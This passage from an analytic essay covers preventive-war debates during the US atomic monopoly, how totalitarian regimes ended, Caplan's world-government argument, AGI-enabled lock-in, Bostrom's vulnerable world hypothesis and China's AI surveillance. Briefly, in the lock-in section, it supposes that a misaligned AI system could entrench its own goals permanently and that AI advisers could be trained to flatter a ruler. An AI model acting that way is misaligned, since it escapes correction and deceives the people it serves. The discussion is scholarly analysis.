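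The veto clause was the most visible obstacle, because the Soviet Union could expect to lose almost any vote on whether it had broken the rules. But removing the clause would probably not have saved the plan. The plan would still have required the Soviet Union, a closed dictatorship, to let foreign inspectors travel freely and to give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs and would always know how to make more. Stalin had ordered a crash programme as soon as the war ended, telling his scientists that a bomb would "remove the great danger from us". The Americans would not disarm first in return for a Soviet promise they could not check.

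### Threats and preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The most quoted is John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the bomb and founded game theory. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he is supposed to have said, and if today at five o'clock, why not at one? The quotation comes from *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine that does not name anyone who heard him say it. If Blair's date of 1950 is right, the Soviet Union already had the bomb when von Neumann made the remark. Blair also writes, without quoting him, that soon after the war von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. We can be fairly confident that he favoured preventive war, but less confident of his exact words.

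The philosopher Bertrand Russell left a much fuller record, and his position changed. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes a private letter of September 1945 in which Russell said that the world could be saved only if America went to war with Russia within two years to "establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb". He added that he would not dream of advocating it. From that autumn, he publicly advocated an ultimatum instead. He wanted the Western countries to form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join it and accept international control of armaments, and threaten war if it refused. In a speech in December 1947, he imagined telling the Russians that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and said he was inclined to think they would give in.

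In a letter of May 1948 to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, Russell repeated that the allies should threaten war over the rejection of Baruch's proposals. But he no longer thought the threat would be enough: "I do not think the Russians will yield without war" (Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*). He thought the war would be worthwhile anyway.

The best-known episode is a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he said that if Soviet aggression continued there were three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered this as a call for a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and the meeting's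 organiser supported Lawson's account in *Philosophic doubt* (Sibthorp, 1970). Russell denied within days that he had urged immediate war. In the talk he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Soviets would see they could not win.

Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's policy. Perkins describes it as a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, calls it a conditional threat meant to prevent war, and thinks that only von Neumann advocated true preventive war. Perkins later replied that the label mattered little to him, since they agreed on what Russell had said. Blitz is right that Russell, unlike von Neumann, offered the Soviet Union a way to avoid war. But Russell admitted in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out, and once he expected the Soviets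 to refuse, his policy meant war in practice.

George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the policy of containing Soviet expansion, had warned in 1947 that open threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down even if it wanted to, because it would lose too much prestige. Russell's ultimatum also carried this risk, and Molotov's reaction to Byrnes suggests that Kennan had a point.

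### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The case for acting quickly depended on how long the monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the forecasts Americans made at the time, and nearly all of them predicted that the monopoly would last longer than it did.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–1965 |
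| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone else, but his forecast of when the Soviet Union would build one was among the worst. He knew that an American-led trust had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that Soviet industry could handle the work after the war. Gordin thinks Groves was right about these obstacles. But Stalin could divert resources from the civilian economy to the bomb, search Central Asia for uranium and take factories from occupied Europe. He also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which Groves seems not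 to have considered. The physicists' forecasts were closer, partly by luck, because they concentrated on the science, which was never the main difficulty.

In 1945, a common forecast was that the Soviet Union would get the bomb in five years, and in 1948 it was still common to predict another five years. Forecasters often didn't say whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a usable arsenal, so they agreed less than they seemed to. Gordin sees the same problem in forecasts of AGI, made worse because nobody knows exactly what AGI will look like.

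These errors affected the choices open to Washington. Groves's forecast gave anyone who believed it little reason to hurry. Even the CIA's 1948 forecast implied several more years in which the American arsenal would grow while the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs. In fact, the United States had only just acquired a substantial stockpile when its monopoly ended.

### Was the advantage decisive?

The United States arguably never had a decisive strategic advantage in these years. It could have killed millions of people, but it could not have stopped the Soviet army from taking Western Europe, and its own officers doubted that bombing would make the Soviet government surrender. To dominate the Soviet Union, it would have had to invade and occupy the largest country in the world. Even destroying just the Soviet bomb project was doubtful, because the Air Force had trouble finding ordinary factories,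 and secret ones would have been harder to find.

The other reading is that the Americans could have dominated the world but did not want to. Truman hated the bomb. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and he mentioned his horror at killing so many people. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reports that Wellerstein, a historian, thinks this experience explains why Truman resisted giving the military custody of the weapons. Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein as writing that Truman "wanted the power to make sure they were not used again".

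Truman was reluctant to use atomic weapons, but in September 1948 he approved a policy that the country must be ready to use them in a war, and he told his defence secretary that he would give the order if he had to. He and his advisers mainly objected to starting such a war. NSC-68, a strategy paper written for Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war because most Americans would find it unacceptable and a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". NSC-68 also objected on practical grounds that victory would make it harder to build a stable international order.

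The two readings overlap, because the weakness of American forces was partly a choice. After the war the air force shrank from 230 groups to 55, only two of them fit for operations. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion and said they needed $23.6 billion just to maintain their existing forces. Truman held them to about $15 billion, partly because he feared rearming would provoke the Soviet Union. A government that meant to rule the world would have spent more on bombers, assembly crews and reconnaissance. The stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, which suggests that production could have risen sooner, though technical problems may explain some of the delay.

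On balance, the first reading better describes what the United States could have done with the forces it had, at least until 1949. However determined it was, it could not have taken control of the Soviet Union with the nine bombs it had in 1946. The second reading is more convincing as an explanation of why those forces stayed so small. On either reading, the American monopoly would not meet pimpale's stricter definition of a decisive advantage, which requires the will to use it.

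Truman's restraint is therefore poor evidence of how another ruler would behave with the same lead. Stalin got his bomb by imposing sacrifices that no American president could have demanded. A dictator with Stalin's methods and American industry would probably have had far more than 170 bombs by 1949 and fewer scruples about using them. He would still have had to find his targets and occupy what remained of the enemy country.

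## How the totalitarian states of the twentieth century ended

Stalin ruled the Soviet Union until he died in 1953, and Mao ruled China until he died in 1976. Both had starved millions of their own people, and neither came close to losing power in a revolt. Hitler lasted twelve years and fell only when foreign armies reached Berlin. Bryan Caplan argues in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that these regimes could have lasted much longer, and that a future one might avoid whatever ended them.

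### Defeat, death and loss of faith

Defeat in war ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks Hitler would have stayed in power for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, and that nobody was pushing him into war, since his generals were more cautious than he was. Caplan's claim that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition is slightly overstated. A carpenter's bomb missed him by minutes in 1939, and a group of officers nearly killed him in July 1944. But the regime survived both attempts and fought on until the Allies had overrun most of the country. Foreign troops also removed the Khmer Rouge, who, according to 80,000 Hours, murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years.

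The Soviet regime softened after Stalin's death without a foreign army removing his successors. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, kept the one-party state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised Communists at home and abroad. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 stopped public discussion of the Party's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, they had more trouble finding a reliable veteran of Stalin's time to lead the country, and in 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. He soon lost control of his moderate reforms. The Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

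China changed faster. After a brief power struggle, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm largely for themselves and began moving towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan regards it as authoritarian rather than totalitarian from then on.

Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Food shortages do not explain the timing of the change. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a rushed attempt to industrialise, caused a famine that killed some 30 million people around 1960 without endangering Communist rule. Reform came later, when life was comparatively good.

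Economic failure still mattered, because it changed what those leaders believed. Senior officials were more likely than anyone else to see foreign countries. Deng toured Japanese factories in 1978, shortly before his reforms began. Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's first president, wrote that a visit to a Texas supermarket in 1989 had made him despair for the Soviet people. These stories fit Caplan's explanation but don't prove it, and he admits that there are very few cases. He counts the fall of the whole Eastern European bloc as roughly one observation, because its Communist governments depended so heavily on Moscow.

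### The people that repression needed

East Germany shows how much labour it took to watch a population before computers could do much of the work. Its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators in 1988, according to the BStU, the agency that later looked after the Stasi's files. The country had about 16 million people, so roughly one in 57 worked for the Stasi in some way. To watch eight billion people at the same ratio, a world government would need about 140 million staff and informers.

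Few of the informers were professionals. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs found that about 620,000 people had informed for the Stasi over its existence, some 12,000 of them West Germans (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008). Their main motive was political belief. The regime was therefore vulnerable to a loss of belief among the people it relied on to watch everyone else.

This surveillance did not save the regime. When workers rose up across East Germany in June 1953, Soviet tanks crushed the uprising. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and armed police held their fire. Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene, and the East German leaders were unwilling to order a massacre without them. On 4 December protesters occupied the Stasi's offices in Erfurt, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd stormed its headquarters in Berlin. By then the Stasi had destroyed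 many of its files, but it did not use force to protect the rest.

The Stasi could tell East Germany's leaders who opposed them, but somebody still had to give the order to shoot, and others had to obey it. Today AI can do much of the watching and listening. If machines also replaced soldiers and police, a ruler would no longer have to worry about them refusing orders.

### North Korea, the survivor

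North Korea is the main exception to this history. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, in 1994 and 2011. Kim Jong Un, the current leader, had his uncle executed in 2013 and probably ordered the murder of his half-brother in 2017. Caplan remarks that Mao could have made his system more likely to outlast him by killing every suspected reformer, including Deng. The Kims have come closer to doing this.

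Caplan calls North Korea's approach the hermit strategy. A regime that cuts its people off from the outside world can keep them, and its own future leaders, from learning how much better others live. But it also cuts itself off from new ideas, and may fall so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk. North Korea has fallen far behind. A famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more, and South Korea's economy is now dozens of times larger. The regime has survived partly because China supports it and partly because it built nuclear weapons, which make an invasion very dangerous however poor the country is. Caplan underestimated how long a backward state might survive once it has such weapons.

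The government of Communist Albania, his other example, collapsed despite its isolation, within about seven years of the death of its dictator, Enver Hoxha, as its Communist neighbours fell. Contact with the outside world does not always soften a ruler either, as shown by Kim Jong Un, who reportedly went to school in Switzerland. Knowing that other countries are richer does not necessarily make a hereditary dictator want to imitate them. He may lose more from reform than a party official does, because he could hardly expect to retire in safety.

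### Caplan's argument about world government

Caplan combines these observations into an argument:

1. Totalitarian rule is secure while its leaders are committed to it, so the dangerous moment comes when a new leader takes over.
2. Contact with freer and richer countries makes possible successors lose faith in the system.
3. Isolation protects their faith, but the regime then falls behind its rivals.
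4. A totalitarian government of the whole world would avoid this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no better-run country for its officials to visit.

A world government of this kind could stagnate safely. Stagnation might even help it, since "avoid all change" is easier to follow than "avoid all change that might weaken us". Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable. Every country would be poor, so officials would learn little by travelling. The main danger to such a system would be a province breaking away and becoming freer.

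Technology could solve the problem of succession in other ways. Caplan imagines brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, drugs that make people docile, and genetic tests used to keep independent-minded people out of government. Rulers might also live much longer. 80,000 Hours reports that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, spent public money on longevity research and had transfusions of young people's blood, but he died at 82.

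Caplan does not expect better surveillance of the public to make much difference. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to the regime came from sceptics inside the party. East Germany's experience supports him. But his distinction between surveillance and mind-reading has become less clear. Software that analysed everything an official wrote for twenty years might identify a future Gorbachev without a brain scan, though it might also wrongly flag many loyal officials.

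### What the 5% means

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He would change this estimate if he knew certain things about the future.

| If Caplan knew that ... | His probability |
|---|---|
| nothing beyond what he knows now | 5% |
| the number of independent countries never falls | 0.1% |
| the number of countries falls to one | 25% |
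| genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents choose freely | 3% |
| the same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These figures imply that Caplan gives political union at most about a 20% chance, because at any higher chance, a 25% risk in a united world would by itself push the total risk above 5%. He thinks almost all the risk comes from worlds in which countries merge.

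Caplan expects any such merger to be gradual and voluntary, much as the European Union grew out of a trading bloc. A world government would begin as a democracy, but might later decay with no free country left to act as a "safety valve". Bostrom suggested to him that one country might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the others. Caplan found this highly implausible because he thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its inventor could reorganise the world. The short American nuclear monopoly supports his view. But his 5% estimate therefore includes little risk from a decisive technological lead, and anyone who expects a fast intelligence explosion has reason to choose a higher figure.

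A thousand years is also a very demanding condition. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving for a thousand years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

For an even chance of lasting that long, a regime's yearly risk of collapse has to be below 0.07%. The risk need not stay constant, since a regime may become safer once it has destroyed its enemies. Still, the calculation shows that a regime that wants to last forever must almost eliminate the usual causes of collapse, rather than just make them somewhat rarer.

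Other estimates are lower, but they measure different things. An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile described Caplan's 5% as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism and called it much too high, because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. But Caplan's estimate only required the regime to last a thousand years. Stephen Clare's 0.3% covers only the next century or so, and the 1 in 30,000 that Althaus read was for a regime that controls the world indefinitely. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless. The important disagreement is over whether anything could lower a regime's yearly risk of ending that much, and AGI is the most discussed candidate.

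### How AGI could preserve a ruler's goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest argument that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They do not say that this is likely.

The first step is to record the ruler's goals. A written constitution is a poor record, because later generations can reinterpret its words. The ruler could instead store an AI system that understands what he wants, or perhaps a digital emulation of his own brain, and his successors could ask it about cases he never foresaw.

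Digital storage can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose a computer holds three copies of every bit, compares them regularly, and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the majority will be wrong only when two copies flip at once. The chance of that is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion.

More copies make it smaller still, as long as they fail independently. Copies in many different places could also survive a fire, an earthquake or a war.

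Next, the ruler needs agents who will carry out the goals. Human officials age and die, and their children may want something else. AGI systems that could do all the work of officials, engineers and soldiers would not age or die, and the ruler would not depend on people with goals of their own. This step assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

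These systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. To guard against this, the regime could keep the original versions and regularly restart from them, or have the originals check important decisions made by the updated systems. A regime can't do this with people. The Politburo, for example, couldn't have the Stalin of 1937 assess Gorbachev before promoting him.

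The last step is to remove outside threats. If nearly all the world's economic and military power stood behind such an institution, no outsider could overthrow it. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that it could then continue until stopping served its own goals or a natural catastrophe destroyed it. The Soviet Union and China softened because of leaders' deaths, disillusioned successors and comparison with other countries, none of which would matter any longer.

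### How a permanent regime might still fail

Error correction protects the record of a goal from damage, but it does not protect the goal's meaning. An instruction to preserve the purity of the nation might still be legible in ten thousand years but have no clear application, because the nation had changed beyond recognition. A stored copy of the ruler could help only if it learned enough to understand the new situation, and learning brings back the risk of drift. Frequent restarts reduce that risk but limit how much the regime's machines can learn. This would be a serious handicap in a world with competitors, but a world government would have none, which is also why Caplan's could survive stagnation.

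The regime might also give its machines the wrong goals from the start, if the alignment problem is harder than the ruler believes. The machines would then preserve something other than what he wanted. His plan would fail, but no one would be freed, since a misaligned system could protect its own goals by the same methods.

Splits among the rulers are a more promising source of failure, at least early on. A group of powerful people has to agree on a goal before anyone can lock it in. After Stalin died, his lieutenants feared the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, so much that they arrested him within months and had him shot. Members of a future ruling circle would have even more reason to fear one another if whoever wrote the machines' instructions could exclude the rest for good. They might fight over the instructions, or agree on a compromise and lock that in. A single dictator could also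 hesitate, because he couldn't change the arrangement later, though he might hesitate less if he were old and had no heir he trusted.

Dictators also make terrible mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Caplan cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler, who declared war on the United States. In Mao's China, local officials reported imaginary harvests, and the state took grain that peasants needed to survive. AI advisers need not fear prison for telling the truth, but a ruler who punished bad news might choose advisers that flattered him and train them to flatter him more effectively.

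It is less clear that such errors would end the regime. Mao's errors killed tens of millions of people, yet he died in office. Hitler's brought down his regime because he had enemies strong enough to take advantage of them. A world government would have no such enemies, so its mistakes would have to be large enough to destroy it on their own, for example by causing a plague or a war between its own armed forces. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously, since they can direct everything towards a single aim.

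Drift, splits and bad information make permanent rule harder to achieve than brief statements of the lock-in argument suggest, but these problems mostly arise while the system is being set up. A regime that survived its first few decades with its machines working as intended would have overcome the difficulties that ended most twentieth-century totalitarian regimes.

### Could too little control be just as dangerous?

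Caplan concludes that the world should avoid political union. Bostrom has the opposite worry. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Keeping the simple method secret would have failed sooner or later, because other physicists would have had the same idea. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and the threat of punishment would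 not deter them.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

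If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, protection against every kind of black ball would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In the policing system Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would examine the recordings as they arrived, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. East Germany's Stasi could never have done this with informers. If the system's cost fell to about $140 per person a year, it would total less than 1% of world output.

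Bostrom says the hypothesis gives one reason to build it, but he does not recommend doing so and leaves the overall balance open. He warns that a surveillance system kept in reserve would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Technical safeguards could lower these risks, for instance by requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can see a recording. He also suggests that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse one from being built in a panic.

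In his reply *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world so vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes two objections, one of which is that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from an engineered virus, and faster research on many fronts would make these defences more likely to arrive in time. This is too optimistic about timing, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people and a terrorist needs to release the virus only once. If masks were enough, the virus would not be a black ball by Bostrom's definition. The disagreement is over how often an antidote will exist, which nobody knows.

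The other objection is more persuasive. A government that polices everyone must first keep itself in power, so it would have to crush dissent as well as terrorism. In many of the deadliest events in history, states killed or starved their own people, and a global police state could do the same on a larger scale. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that tyranny may produce people who want to destroy civilisation. His example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it.

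By Caplan's estimates, a thousand years of totalitarianism is about 25 percentage points more likely if the world becomes one country than if the number of countries never falls. If unification causes the whole difference, and such a tyranny would be exactly as bad as the devastation Bostrom fears, then world government is worth the risk only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than about 25 points. Caplan accepts this kind of trade-off in principle. He writes that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people who announce such emergencies are usually wrong.

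Some protection is possible without making everyone wear a camera or putting the world under a single government. Bostrom suggests monitoring the riskiest biological laboratories more closely, and leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of supervised companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Such measures would not stop every black ball.

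## China's surveillance state and its use of AI

Caplan doubted that closer surveillance of the public would do much to keep a dictatorship in power. China is the best place to test his view. Its government approved a national digital surveillance system in 2001, has added to it ever since, and publishes enough of its contracts for outsiders to measure some of the effects. The evidence suggests that face recognition has helped local police prevent unrest. We can infer much less from it about whether AI could keep the Communist Party in power indefinitely.

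### Cameras and city platforms

China has no official count of its surveillance cameras. A state magazine boasted of 20 million in 2017, and one estimate for Skynet, the national camera programme, is 600 million, or more than two for every five people. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites both figures. The gap between them shows how rough such estimates are.

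A camera is far more useful to the police if software can match the faces it records to a database of identities. In 2020 a police newspaper described how a system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street and alerted officers, who arrested him within 17 minutes. The newspaper presumably chose a successful case, and even then the system still needed officers to make the arrest.

China has found it harder to combine its surveillance data than to collect it. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and judged the coordination of surveillance equipment "partial at best". Cities have tried to fix this with platforms called "city brains". The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021 and handles tasks ranging from rubbish collection to emergency calls. One town in the district ordered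 software to detect illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered.

### The Xinjiang platform

China has used these methods most harshly in Xinjiang, a region in the far west where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about individuals from many sources. Human Rights Watch (2019) learned how it works by reverse engineering the phone app that connects officials to it. The platform links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics, checks their behaviour for supposed signs of trouble, and flags anyone it rates as a possible threat. Officials then investigate these people and send some of them to "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

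Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them before officials evaluated them. The reasons included lawful travel and personal relationships. Early versions also misidentified people or wrongly classified them as high risk, and Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow the platform unquestioningly. South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* quotes Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch calling such predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression.

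Wang's criticism is fair, but an inaccurate system can still frighten people. A government that doesn't mind imprisoning the innocent has little need to avoid false alarms. Xinjiang resembles the stage of terror Arendt describes in which the police move on from real opponents to people who count as enemies under the ideology. Its forced indoctrination and religious restrictions also make it the part of China where rule comes closest to totalitarian.

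### Censorship and language models

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for censoring their own users. This has created a market in which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms. Software scans text, images and video, deletes obvious violations within seconds, and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to understand satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. They expect better AI to reduce this need.

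Developers must also censor their language models. A national standard requires them to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, and to exclude any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or undesirable".

Since early 2025, many local police forces have announced that they are adding language models to their systems, usually DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Hangzhou's police did so in February 2025. A county police bureau in Gansu said its version could analyse suspects' movements and the characteristics of vehicles. The prison administration in Fujian is using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications and family backgrounds. These models could help with the problem ChinaFile identified, because they can read and summarise records that different offices keep in different forms. Ryan and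 colleagues think the police are still at an early stage of using them.

Some of the new software also monitors officials. In Shanghai, a system for prosecutors recommends whether to bring charges and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the system recommends must explain why and get a superior's approval. Caplan thought the main threat to a totalitarian regime came from sceptics among its own officials. A ruler could use the same method to find officials who were reluctant to enforce his orders, though Shanghai's system covers only criminal cases.

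### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

The most thorough quantitative study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines whether unrest leads police to buy face recognition, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the purchases help Chinese AI firms innovate.

Their measure of unrest comes from a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, which they divided into protests, demands and threats. Only about a quarter were protests in the ordinary sense. From nearly three million government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019, they identified 28,023 between face-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. They then compared prefectures, administrative areas that usually include a city and its surroundings, in each three-month period.

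Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that arose because of the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest, but it is unlikely to make a police department order software. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors from 18 weather variables, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. This estimate depends somewhat on how the procedure randomly divides the data, and the median from 100 divisions was 0.24.

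Measuring the effect of the technology on later unrest is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition appear to cause protests. The study instead asks whether weather that favours unrest has less effect in places where the police already own more of the technology. The main estimate is roughly

effect of such weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A,

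where A is the amount of face recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average amount, the effect is 0.92. With one standard deviation more it is 0.69, a quarter less. When police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

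Unlike the weather, which is effectively random, police purchases may reflect other differences between prefectures. Those that bought a lot of face recognition might also have had more competent governments. If so, AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies should also have been associated with less unrest, but it was not to any significant degree. Accounting for police hiring also changed the result little. Police who bought the software may still have improved in other ways at the same time, for example by recruiting informers, which the study could not measure. The 0.23 estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although it is once the researchers allow for differences in population.

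Buying face recognition also changed police hiring. A year later, departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. If a dictatorship needs fewer police, there are fewer people who might refuse its orders.

Winning a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest also led a firm to produce about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, though the program that sorted products by customer was only 72% accurate. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the contracts gave firms money and access to government data that they could also use in other work. They describe a possible cycle in which repression funds innovation and innovation makes repression more effective. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

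### Arresting opponents instead of buying support

A dictator can also prevent unrest by making people better off. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) argues that digital surveillance makes this less attractive. Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented people, of whom only ten would organise a protest. If the government can't tell who the ten are, it has to keep the other 990 content, for example with better schools and pensions, so that nobody follows the organisers. If it can identify the organisers, arresting them is much cheaper.

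Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the gradual rollout of the Golden Shield Project, the surveillance system approved in 2001. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and Xu compared how their spending changed with how it changed in the other 280. For the second phase, which added street cameras, he compared 660 pilot counties and districts with the rest, using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017.

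Where the police had the new systems, spending on public security and arrests of activists rose, while spending on welfare and other public goods fell. Xu identified the first-phase prefectures from awards that the police ministry gave for excellent work, but energetic police forces might have won awards and arrested more people even without the new systems. The camera pilots are better evidence because the ministry spread them fairly evenly across the country, and past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose.

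Xu's theory predicts a dictatorship that leaves most people alone and quietly removes a few. This describes much of China fairly well, but not Xinjiang, where the government had individual data on millions of people and still detained a huge number of them. Better information makes selective repression possible, but the ruler still decides how many people to treat as enemies.

### The protests of November 2022

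All these data predate the protests of late 2022, China's largest recent test. On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people blamed the strict Covid lockdown for trapping the victims. Protests began in Urumqi and spread within days to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. Some called for the country's leader, Xi Jinping, to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

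Surveillance therefore failed to prevent protests even in the region where it was most intense, but it was much more effective afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, visited them at home, and warned them not to protest again. Police also had phone trackers, which probably helped them identify many of these people. The protests did not resume on that scale, but the end of the lockdowns had also removed the main grievance. It is unclear how far the protests caused the lockdowns to end, because the virus was already spreading and the restrictions were hurting the economy.

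A system for finding known troublemakers is poorly suited to an event that angers millions of ordinary people at once. Beraja and colleagues measured how face recognition affected everyday local unrest, so their results may not apply to a national crisis.

Surveillance could also provoke resistance. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, theorizes that surveillance usually creates fear, because citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, but that it can also give them an occasion to coordinate if they have access to public information. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, used two survey experiments with over 2,000 respondents to study how reactions depend on whether people know that the state intends to control them. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point out that the Chinese state largely conceals digital control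 and uses propaganda to make it seem normal. If people resent surveillance more once they understand its purpose, a government has good reason to hide it. However, people who express resentment in a survey may still not join a protest.

### What the leaders still can't see

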